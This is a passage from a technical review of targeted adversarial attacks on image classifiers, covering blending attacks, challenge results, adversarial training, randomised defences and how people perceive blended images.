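The loss is zero when the two lists of features point in the same direction. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, is lower when CD-MTA's own encoder can recover the target image's features from the perturbation. Neither loss uses class labels, so the attack can target classes absent from its training. Once trained, it doesn't need to query the classifier it attacks.

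Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as targets. The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GAKer, an earlier method, also takes a target image.

| Attacked network | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 23% | 57% |
| EfficientNet | 13% | 48% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24% | 35% |
| VGG-19 | 26% | 33% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 19% |
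| DeiT | 5% | 15% |
| ViT | 1% | 9% |
| Inception v3 | 6% | 7% |

CD-MTA's success rate was only 63% even on ResNet-50, the network that had guided its training. A larger λ can raise the success rate of a blend, but CD-MTA lacks that option.

The attack was weaker on classifiers for other datasets. With the same surrogate, it succeeded in 8% to 11% of cases on bird species, 10% to 21% on aircraft models and 9% to 17% on car models. These modest rates are well above chance, which is about 0.5% for 200 bird species. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have ten classes, the rates were 12% and 7%. If a classifier always gave the same label, the attack would succeed 10% of the time when averaged over all ten targets, so it achieved little or nothing on these two datasets.

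*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed Frequency Inputs* (2024) mixes the high frequencies of other images into the input only while computing a surrogate model's gradients, to make the direction of each step more stable.

Many diffusion-based attacks use no target image. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffAttack converts the source image into a latent code and changes that code by following the classifier's gradient back through the denoising steps. *NatADiff* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards the boundary between the true class and a target class. It picks the target class whose name is most similar in meaning to the true one, which is probably an easier target than a random class.

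## Results against defended classifiers

Most of the distances given so far come from networks that were not trained to resist attacks. The blending attack comes from a competition that ran targeted attacks against networks that teams had built to resist them.

### The rules of the 2018 challenge

The Adversarial Vision Challenge used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. Brendel and colleagues chose this dataset because full ImageNet requires too much computing power and people often cannot recognise the pictures in CIFAR-10. They collected the test pictures themselves and kept most of them secret until the end of the challenge.

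In the NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, teams could enter a defended classifier, an untargeted attack or a targeted attack. For each source image, an attack could submit up to 1,000 images to the classifier and received only labels in return. An attack's score was the median L2 distance between the source images and the adversarial images it produced against the five best classifiers, so lower scores were better. The organisers' instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, specify pixel values between 0 and 1.

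AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)* set the penalty for finding no image with the target label at the distance from the source image to the uniform grey image mentioned earlier. With 12,288 values per picture and the standard deviation of 0.27 assumed before, two unrelated pictures are about √(2 × 0.27² × 12,288) ≈ 42 apart. A grey image that matches the average brightness is only √(0.27² × 12,288) ≈ 30 away. A blend therefore beats the failure score only if it gets the target label at a λ below about 30/42 ≈ 0.71. This ratio is 1/√2 for any standard deviation.

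### How the attacks scored

The targeted track had 63 participants, compared with 96 in the untargeted track and 352 in the defence track. Neither the organisers' chapter nor the official page gives a score for the interpolation baseline. The chapter compares defences against only the untargeted baseline attacks.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, plain blends had median distances of 24 to 27 on undefended Tiny ImageNet networks. If they used the same pixel scale as the challenge, those blends crossed the decision boundary at about λ = 0.6. As a rough guess, a similar result in the challenge would have beaten the failure score by only 3 to 6.

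Scores do exist for the Boundary Attack, another of the targeted baselines. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who took second place in the targeted track, measured it against the top five classifiers with and without their own additions:

| Attack, after 1,000 queries | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 20.2 |
| With low-frequency steps | 15.1 |
| With low-frequency steps and surrogate gradients | 9.5 |

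The first result is about half the distance between two unrelated pictures, so after 1,000 queries the unmodified Boundary Attack had done little better than a good blend does in ten queries. In one example, the source image showed a fire salamander and the target class was a sulphur butterfly. The unmodified attack reached a distance of 9.4, and the butterfly was still clearly visible. With both additions, the distance fell to 4.4 and the butterfly almost disappeared.

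Causing any wrong label was much easier than causing a chosen one. Brunner's team also tried untargeted random guessing, which adds noise of a set length and shortens it after each success. Independent noise at each pixel reached a median of 11.15, and smooth noise reached 4.28. The smooth version was meant as a dummy entry but was good enough for the top ten of the untargeted track.

The winners of the targeted track, a team from Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, averaged the logits of two adversarially trained surrogate networks, ran three gradient attacks on the result and kept the closest image that fooled the classifier under attack. The third-placed team, JeromeR, used an unblended training image when its surrogates failed. By the estimates above, this scored about 42, worse than the score of about 30 for an outright failure. The difference mattered little if the attack succeeded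 on most images, because a median does not depend on how far the worst results lie above it. Using ten more queries to blend the training image would usually have removed the disadvantage.

Brendel and colleagues also ran the five best targeted attacks against the three best defences and examined the smallest perturbations for three pictures. These perturbations were substantially larger than those from untargeted attacks and contained visible parts of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of pizza. All three defences used adversarial training, which may explain these features.

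### Why gradient masking does not stop a blend

Some defences appear to work only because they hide useful gradients from the attacker, which is called gradient masking. They do not move the decision boundary, so adversarial examples are just as close to the original images, but gradient-based attacks no longer find them.

The three-pixel example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the classifier turns a score s into a target-class probability of 1/(1 + e^(−cs)). The source image has a score of −0.35. With c = 1, the gradient of this probability is useful. With c = 1,000, the probability at the source image is about 10^−152, and its gradient is far smaller than the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store. The computer therefore rounds the gradient to zero, and an attack that follows it cannot move from the source image.

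The label depends only on the sign of the score, and c does not change that sign. The blend therefore still crosses the decision boundary at λ = 0.25 with a perturbation of 0.235, and the shortest perturbation is still 0.117. An attacker with full access could also undo this particular masking by taking the gradient of the score instead of the probability.

Label-only attacks can therefore expose defences whose robustness is overestimated in tests with gradient attacks. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) proposes using its sign-based attack as such a check. On several defences said to have record robustness, measured accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, the most popular gradient attack.

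A plain blend fools both a classifier that masks its gradients and one that is robust, so it can't distinguish them. In both cases the perturbation far exceeds the usual limits, and its size is only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would succeed. To tell the two classifiers apart, the attacker has to refine the blend until the perturbation falls below the limit or stops shrinking.

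### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moves the boundary itself. For each batch of training pictures, the method searches for the perturbations within a limit ε that raise the network's loss the most, usually by taking several gradient steps. It then adjusts the weights W to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. In symbols, it looks for

min over W of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; W) ]

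where L is the loss for a picture x with the correct label y, and E averages over the training pictures.

The winning defence in the challenge used a variant called TRADES, which adds the loss on the unaltered picture to the largest change in the network's output that a perturbation within the limit can cause. A weight on one of the terms lets the developer trade accuracy for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, reports that the entry's mean L2 distance under the best untargeted attacks was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. The third-placed defence trained on the closest adversarial example it could find for each picture, up to an L2 distance of 2, instead of the most damaging one within a fixed limit.

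Successful adversarial training increases the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Following the gradient also produces an image that resembles another class, not just a grainy copy of the original. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used the gradient to search for the image with the highest loss within a given distance of the original. With adversarially trained networks, people could often mistake the results for pictures of the other class. The distance limits were much larger than those used in training, so the experiment does not show that small perturbations also look this way.

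Tsipras and colleagues also blended the original image linearly with the final image from this search, and the intermediate images looked plausible. The blending attack uses the same formula, but here the second image comes from the network's gradients and already resembles the first, so the two blend more smoothly than unrelated photographs would.

They take the visible features as further evidence that adversarial training does not necessarily mask gradients. If following the gradient leads to a recognisable picture of another class, the gradient still contains useful directions.

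### Does the blend come closer to the best attack?

If defenses make the shortest successful perturbation longer and more like the target class, less of a blend's length should be unnecessary. None of the studies discussed here measured this directly by comparing blends with the shortest perturbations on the same defended network.

A simple model by Tsipras and colleagues shows that the answer can depend on the measure of distance. Each input has a label y of −1 or +1. Its first feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of the other n features equals ηy plus normal noise of standard deviation 1, where η is small. An ordinary classifier averages these n weak features and is almost always right. An adversary who can change every feature by 2η reverses the sign of that average, so a robust classifier has to rely on the first feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

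Take n = 10,000 and η = 0.04, and blend a typical input labelled −1 with a typical one labelled +1. Both classifiers change their answer at about λ = 0.5, which gives these lengths:

| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest L∞ perturbation | 0.04 | 1 |
| Blend's L∞ perturbation | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Ratio | 70 | 2.8 |
| Shortest L2 perturbation | 4 | 1 |
| Blend's L2 perturbation | 71 | 71 |
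| Ratio | 18 | 71 |

Training against one kind of perturbation does not necessarily protect against another. The blend is identical for both classifiers, but the best attack does much worse against the robust one in L∞ distance, so the gap between the blend and the best attack almost closes. In L2 distance the gap widens, because the robust classifier depends on a single feature that an attacker can change without changing others.

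For real networks, published figures allow an estimate of how much larger a blend's perturbation is than necessary. If a blend of two unrelated CIFAR images crosses the decision boundary halfway between them, its L2 perturbation is about 10.5. On an ordinary network, HopSkipJump reached a chosen label with a median perturbation of 0.21, about a fiftieth of the blend's. For 87% of test images, standard attacks on the most robust network in the L2 ranking find no perturbation of up to 0.5 that changes the label. For those images, the blend's perturbation is at most about 21 times as large as the smallest one that changes the label.

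On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues found images that an ordinary ResNet-50 confidently assigned to the target class at a distance of only 3.1 from the source image. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the distance was 11. A typical blend is 85 from the source, which is about 27 times the distance for the ordinary model and 8 times the distance for the adversarially trained one.

Both estimates suggest that the gap narrows by more than half, but they assume that the blend crosses into the target class at the same weight on a defended network. In a linear classifier, that weight depends only on the ratio of the two margins, so it doesn't change if adversarial training enlarges both by the same factor. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less confident about the target images, at 0.88 instead of 0.99, which suggests a later crossing. The blend would then get longer too, and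 the gap would narrow less.

Refinement is clearly harder against defended classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.03, Yuan and colleagues found that GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries fell from 81% on an ordinary network to 5.7% on networks defended by adversarial training or TRADES. HopSkipJump's fell from 52% to about 1%. Reza and colleagues tested 200 targeted pairs against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and described their attacks as still effective, but they measured how far the perturbation shrank, not whether it met a strict limit. There is little other evidence on targeted attacks. Ma and colleagues, for example, ran only untargeted attacks on their defended networks.

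### How robust the best classifiers are

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench ranking with ordinary networks. The ranking tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and counts the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. Versions of one method from 2024, MeanSparse, lead all four lists:

| Dataset and limit | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Points below the best ordinary network, without attack |
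|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12.2 |

When Bunzel published these figures in July 2026, the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, so the figures may understate what current methods can do. The last column overstates the accuracy loss from robustness, since the best ordinary networks often use stronger designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss across all models ranged from 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit to 17.5 points for CIFAR-100.

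It is still an open question whether classifiers must lose some accuracy to become robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in the simple model above, a classifier with 99% accuracy can keep at most 19% accuracy under attack. But this result depends on their model's assumption that no feature is both reliable and hard to change. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between real image classes, and these are large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

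If no perturbation within a limit changes how a picture is classified, no blend within that limit does either. The accuracies under attack are therefore cautious estimates of the share of pictures that stay correctly classified under every blend within the limit. The true share is probably much higher, since these limits allow a blend to include only 1.6% to 3.1% of a typical target image.

### Random answers

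A defense can also add fresh random noise to every input image, so the same blend may get different labels on different queries. The challenge rules prohibited this, although one of the baseline classifiers used fixed noise.

For a linear classifier with two classes, noise with a standard deviation σ at every value gives a blend the label t with probability

Φ((λ − λ*) · d cos θ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the two pictures and θ is the angle between the line and the shortest route across the boundary. The label is uncertain over a stretch of about σ/(d cos θ) on either side of the crossing. For CIFAR pictures 21 apart, with σ = 0.05 and 1/cos θ = 50, this is 12% of the line in each direction. Because the blend approaches the boundary at such a shallow angle, even modest noise blurs a long stretch of it.

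Bisection can go wrong in two ways, with different consequences. Take the pictures 100 apart with a crossing at 0.46:

- **The classifier wrongly withholds the label t at 0.5.** The search moves to the upper half, gets t at every later midpoint and ends just above 0.5. The perturbation is 50 instead of 46, and the blend is valid.
- **The classifier wrongly answers t at 0.25.** The search moves to the lower half, never gets t again and returns the blend at 0.25. The perturbation of 25 looks like a great improvement, but the classifier will usually give this image its original label.

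An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If a single answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time, and ten halvings take 50 queries. Repetition helps little very close to the crossing, where the answers are almost random, but a mistake there barely changes the perturbation.

Refinement has no such margin for error. HopSkipJump begins by testing changes with a length of about 0.0006 on a typical ImageNet blend. Noise of only 0.02 per value has a length of 7.8, about 13,000 times as long. PopSkipJump adapts the attack to allow for random answers, but needs more queries.

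The defender's difficulty is that noise also confuses the classifier on ordinary pictures. Zimmer and colleagues therefore apply a defence only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold τ. This disturbs the search near the boundary but spares most ordinary pictures, and it needs no retraining. The table shows some of their results for random noise on CIFAR-10, where the robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which PopSkipJump failed to stay within an L2 limit of 3:

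| Noise per value | Applied to | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Every picture | 82% | 71% |
| 0.05 | Confidence below 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.05 | Confidence below 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.07 | Every picture | 65% | 60% |

With the third setting, the classifier is almost as robust as with the last and classifies far more ordinary pictures correctly. Zimmer and colleagues report that robust accuracy against PopSkipJump rose by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2 points. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by at most 1 point, because PopSkipJump failed on 97% of pictures even without a defence.

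These gains are uncertain. Each robust accuracy comes from 100 images, so chance can shift it by about 5 points in either direction. Some results also fluctuate as the threshold rises. With light JPEG compression as the defence, robust accuracy against the attack SurFree on CIFAR-100 was 47%, 90%, 51% and 94% at four successive thresholds. The attacks were also untargeted and used at least 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 83% against PopSkipJump, compared with 43% for the selective defence at the same ordinary accuracy, but it did somewhat worse than the selective defence against SurFree.

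A plain blend can largely avoid the selective defence if the attacker accepts a longer perturbation. In the earlier two-class example, the target class's probability was 1/(1 + e^(−20(λ − 0.46))). With a threshold of 0.8, the defence acts only between λ = 0.39 and λ = 0.53. Answers outside this range are consistent, so the attacker can choose λ just above 0.53, which lengthens the perturbation from 46 to 53. The attacker cannot see the confidence, but several identical answers in a row are a good sign that the blend is outside the range.

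### Query limits

Swaminathan and Akgün put practical limits at a few hundred to a few thousand queries, since many commercial services charge for each one. These limits don't affect blending, which needs about ten queries, but they make refinement much less effective. CGBA-H, for example, removed 95% of the blend's perturbation with 20,000 queries but only a third with 1,000.

A blending attacker can spend the remaining queries on more target images. Tiny ImageNet has about 500 training images per class. Testing each new image with one query, as described earlier, takes 499 queries after the first bisection. In random order, about six images should improve on all earlier ones and each need their own bisection. The total is about 570 queries, so an entrant in the challenge could have tried every training image of the target class and still had more than 400 queries left for refinement.

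The challenge also required classifiers to treat each image separately, so they could not recognise images that an attack had submitted before. A commercial service can keep a record of past submissions. Refinement would then be easier to notice than bisection, because it sends thousands of nearly identical images. In a bisection, the first few midpoints are far apart and only the last few are very similar. An attacker who stops after five halvings sends few near-copies and loses little precision.

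## What people see in a blended image

An attack succeeds once the classifier labels the blend t, but that label is wrong only if the blend doesn't show the target class. At λ = 1 the blend is a real picture of that class, so the label is correct. As λ increases toward 1, the label t stops being wrong at some point, which need not be the crossing point.

Researchers usually decide the correct label for an altered image by convention. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) treats the label people gave the original image as correct and assumes that a small perturbation doesn't change it. The paper also notes that a perturbed image is no longer a photograph of a real scene, so its true class is hard to define. This convention suits blends less well than most attacks, because blends combine two real scenes and their perturbations are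 rarely small.

Whether the label t is wrong depends on what people see:

- People see only the source object. The classifier has made an error.
- People see both objects. The label t is incomplete but not false.
- People see only the target object. The classifier is right, and keeping the source label would be the error.

### One distance, three outcomes

The L2 distance does not separate these cases. Take a 224 × 224 photograph of a car and a perturbation of length 19. The perturbation can blend an unrelated dog photograph into the whole picture at about 13% weight, which looks like a faint haze over the car. A perturbation of the same length can instead copy a sharp dog face of about 29 × 29 pixels into one place at full weight. If the face is on an empty stretch of road, the picture shows a car and a dog. If the car is far away and smaller than the face, the face can cover it and leave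 only the dog.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give examples from ImageNet in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed it by 22. They call random noise with the same L2 norm imperceptible. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) shows an even smaller change, to a single pixel, that turns a 6 into a 5 for human viewers.

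### What people report seeing in blends

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested blends on people. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The typical distance between their ImageNet pictures was about 130, so a limit of 30 on the distance from the original picture allowed blends with about 23% of the target image. Within this limit, people chose the target class no more often than for unaltered pictures. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that the probability of choosing the target class exceeds 10% only at a distance of 47, where the blend contains about 36% of the target image.

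A blend within the usual strict limits contains at most about 3% of a typical target image, so people would see only the source object, and the classifier would be wrong to label the blend t. The unrefined blends that Reza and colleagues measured were typically a distance of 85 from the source image, which is probably far enough for the target object to be easy to see.

In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images* (2018), Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues showed 300 people blends of ImageNet photographs with λ = 0.5 for 100 milliseconds each and asked them to type what they saw. They also checked whether the top five classes of the network VGG-19 for each blend included any of its top five for either photograph.

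| | One picture recognised | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.5% | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| VGG-19 | 76.5% | 17.4% | 6.0% |

People often saw nothing recognisable, which the three cases leave out. When people and the network each recognised a single picture, they picked the same one 79% of the time. Both usually picked the picture with stronger changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This property alone predicted 74% of people's choices and 77% of the network's. A blend with a strong-edged target image may therefore cross the boundary early, but people are also more likely to see the target in it, which makes the label t more defensible. With more time to look, people would probably notice both pictures more often.

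The blend weight at which people's answers change varies from picture to picture. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) told 81 people which two CIFAR-10 classes each blend contained and asked them to estimate each class's share. The typical estimates followed an S-shaped curve that passed close to one half for equal blends, but individual pictures varied widely. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. Their average confidence fell from 0.79 for 90:10 blends to 0.63 for equal ones. In a small follow-up, eight people could assign probabilities to all ten classes, and some gave weight to a class that neither picture belonged to. Networks also give some blends a third label, which may at least partly reflect real ambiguity in the picture.

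### A car and a dog in the same picture

Diehl and colleagues paste patches of the target class into the source image. They object to their own results on the grounds that a picture plainly containing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial just because the classifier answers "dog". They argue that tests on high-resolution pictures should stop relying on the top label alone. A test could count the classifier as correct if the source class is among its k highest-ranked classes, or use a system that detects several objects at once.

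The top-k remedy would stop only some blends from counting as successful attacks. In Gruber and colleagues' test, VGG-19's top five classes reflected just one of the two pictures in 76.5% of equal blends. If that picture is the target image in half of these cases, a top-five test would still count about 38% of equal blends as successful attacks. Detecting several objects addresses the objection better, since the correct answer for Diehl's picture is "car and dog".

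However, a system that acts on one label is still open to attack. Suppose a website blocks photographs that its classifier labels "revolver". An attacker could add a small dog to the corner of such a photograph so that the classifier labels it "dog". That label is partly true, but the website would then publish the photograph, and every visitor could still see the gun. The objection is therefore a sound criticism of what such tests reveal about a classifier's vision, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the security risk. The risk is lower where a person also checks the picture, because the added dog is easy to notice.

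*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds a second object to the image. The attack uses an image generator to place a less prominent object, the carrier, beside the main subject, then follows a classifier's gradient towards the target class. Each step has a fixed overall size, so larger changes to the carrier mean smaller changes to the subject. For example, if the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest of the picture, its total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the subject's share of the step is 3/5. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 raises the total to 13 and lowers the subject's share to 3/13.

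The carrier can be an object of the target class or something that only resembles it. Attacks using carriers of the target class transferred best to other classifiers, but Diehl's objection applies most strongly to them because the picture then contains the target object. Jiang and colleagues report that people still saw the original subject as the main content in successfully attacked images. This supports calling the single label misleading, but it doesn't make the label false.

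### When the classifier is right to change its answer

Tramèr and colleagues study the opposite failure, in which the picture's true class changes but the classifier's answer does not. An invariance-based adversarial example x′ meets three conditions:

1. The classifier gives x′ the same label as the source image.
2. People give x′ a different label, and still recognise it as belonging to some class.
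3. The distance between x′ and the source image is at most ε.

They built such examples from MNIST digits. Under an L∞ limit, they chose a plausible new digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a source image of a 1. They rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training pictures of that digit and picked the version closest to the source image. They then moved each pixel of the source image towards this version as far as the limit allowed, much like the clipped blend described earlier. Another version of the method changed only a few pixels, 26 on average in successful cases. It grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to change the digit.

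Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

| Change | How made | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | Automatically | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Robust classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on the digits that people had relabelled. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network assigned the new label in 33% of cases, while a network adversarially trained for that limit never did. These two figures come from only about 20 pictures, but the other robust networks also did worse than the undefended one.

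One defence was mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of test pictures correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically made examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, the match was 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the correct answer never changes within the limit.

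Under the same assumption, a standard test penalises a classifier that switches to t and rewards one that keeps the source label, even if people see the target class in a blend within the limit. Uniform blends of photographs are unlikely to cause this problem under strict limits, because they contain so little of the target image, but more carefully designed changes can. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures.

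*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports two cases in which attacks within the stricter limit of 8/255 changed a defended classifier's answer, from "house" to "road" in one and from "sea" to "mountain" in the other. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same new labels. Two pictures and a short list are weak evidence, but they suggest that even this limit, the usual one for CIFAR, doesn't always preserve what people see.

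### Whether small perturbations shift people's choices

Elsayed's group tested whether perturbations designed for networks also affect people. They computed perturbations with an L∞ size of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, using ten networks and a layer that imitates the eye's blurring. Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures, which preserved their strength but removed their effect on networks.

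In the cat and dog test, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the control pictures. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose "cat" or "dog". They chose the target class more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see. Without a time limit, people generally still recognised the original class.

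Elsayed and colleagues showed images briefly, partly because this leaves the brain less time for feedback, which the tested networks lack. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* casts doubt on this reason, since shorter displays did not make people's errors more like networks' errors. Short displays may have revealed the effect simply because they made people less certain.

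*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used L∞ changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each perturbed towards a different class, and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. With changes of 2 levels, they chose the version perturbed towards that class 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network not used to make the perturbations did so 85% of the time. When people had to name the class of a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The perturbations do influence people, but far too weakly to make the label t correct.

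Other experiments give conflicting results on how well people's labels match those of networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the labels networks give to such pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial clues. After controlling for the choice of pictures and answers, it finds agreement close to chance.

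*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a much higher standard for a targeted attack on people. A small perturbation should make an observer classify any picture as any class chosen in advance, such as a picture of bananas as a crocodile. Gaziv and colleagues came closest to this standard. They used gradients from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to make perturbations with an L2 size of 30, the limit at which blends had no effect. People then chose the target class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had no targeted effect on people.

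This size is about 20 levels per pixel value on average, so the changes are small compared with a typical blend but larger than the usual limits. The result also suggests that refining a blend can have opposite effects on its appearance, depending on the network. Refinement tends to remove the visible target object when the network is ordinary, but when it is adversarially trained, the remaining perturbation may concentrate the features that people recognise, like the dog faces in the challenge's best targeted attacks. In that case, a smaller L2 distance doesn't guarantee that people see less of the target class.

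### Alternatives to L2 distance

L2 overstates some changes. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that slight shifts and rotations can look harmless even though small pixel noise cannot reproduce them. Diehl and colleagues proposed replacing L2 and L∞ with measures based on human perception. One alternative is SSIM, which some label-only attacks already use.

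Newer measures compare features from trained networks. To measure how well the subject survives, Jiang and colleagues compare features from DINOv3, an image network, and check how much the subject's outline still overlaps with the original. These measures suit their goal of preserving the subject, but they don't show whether the label t is wrong, because a picture can preserve the car perfectly and still contain a dog.

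Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with people's labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a measure would put every picture closer to all the other pictures of its class than to any picture of another class. A classifier could then store one labelled picture per class and always be correct by giving each new picture the label of the closest one. Practical measures can therefore only approximate people's judgement.

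Asking people avoids this problem, but the result depends on what they are asked. *IAP* (2025) asked 28 people with machine learning experience to pick the attacked picture from pairs of attacked and clean ones. They identified its camouflaged patches 4.2% of the time and an ordinary attack's patches 94.5% of the time. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of attacks with no limit on pixel distance, and found that people could easily tell the altered pictures from real ones. Both studies measure whether people notice an alteration. A blend can look altered and still show only a car, so judging the label t requires asking people which objects they see, as Gruber and colleagues did.
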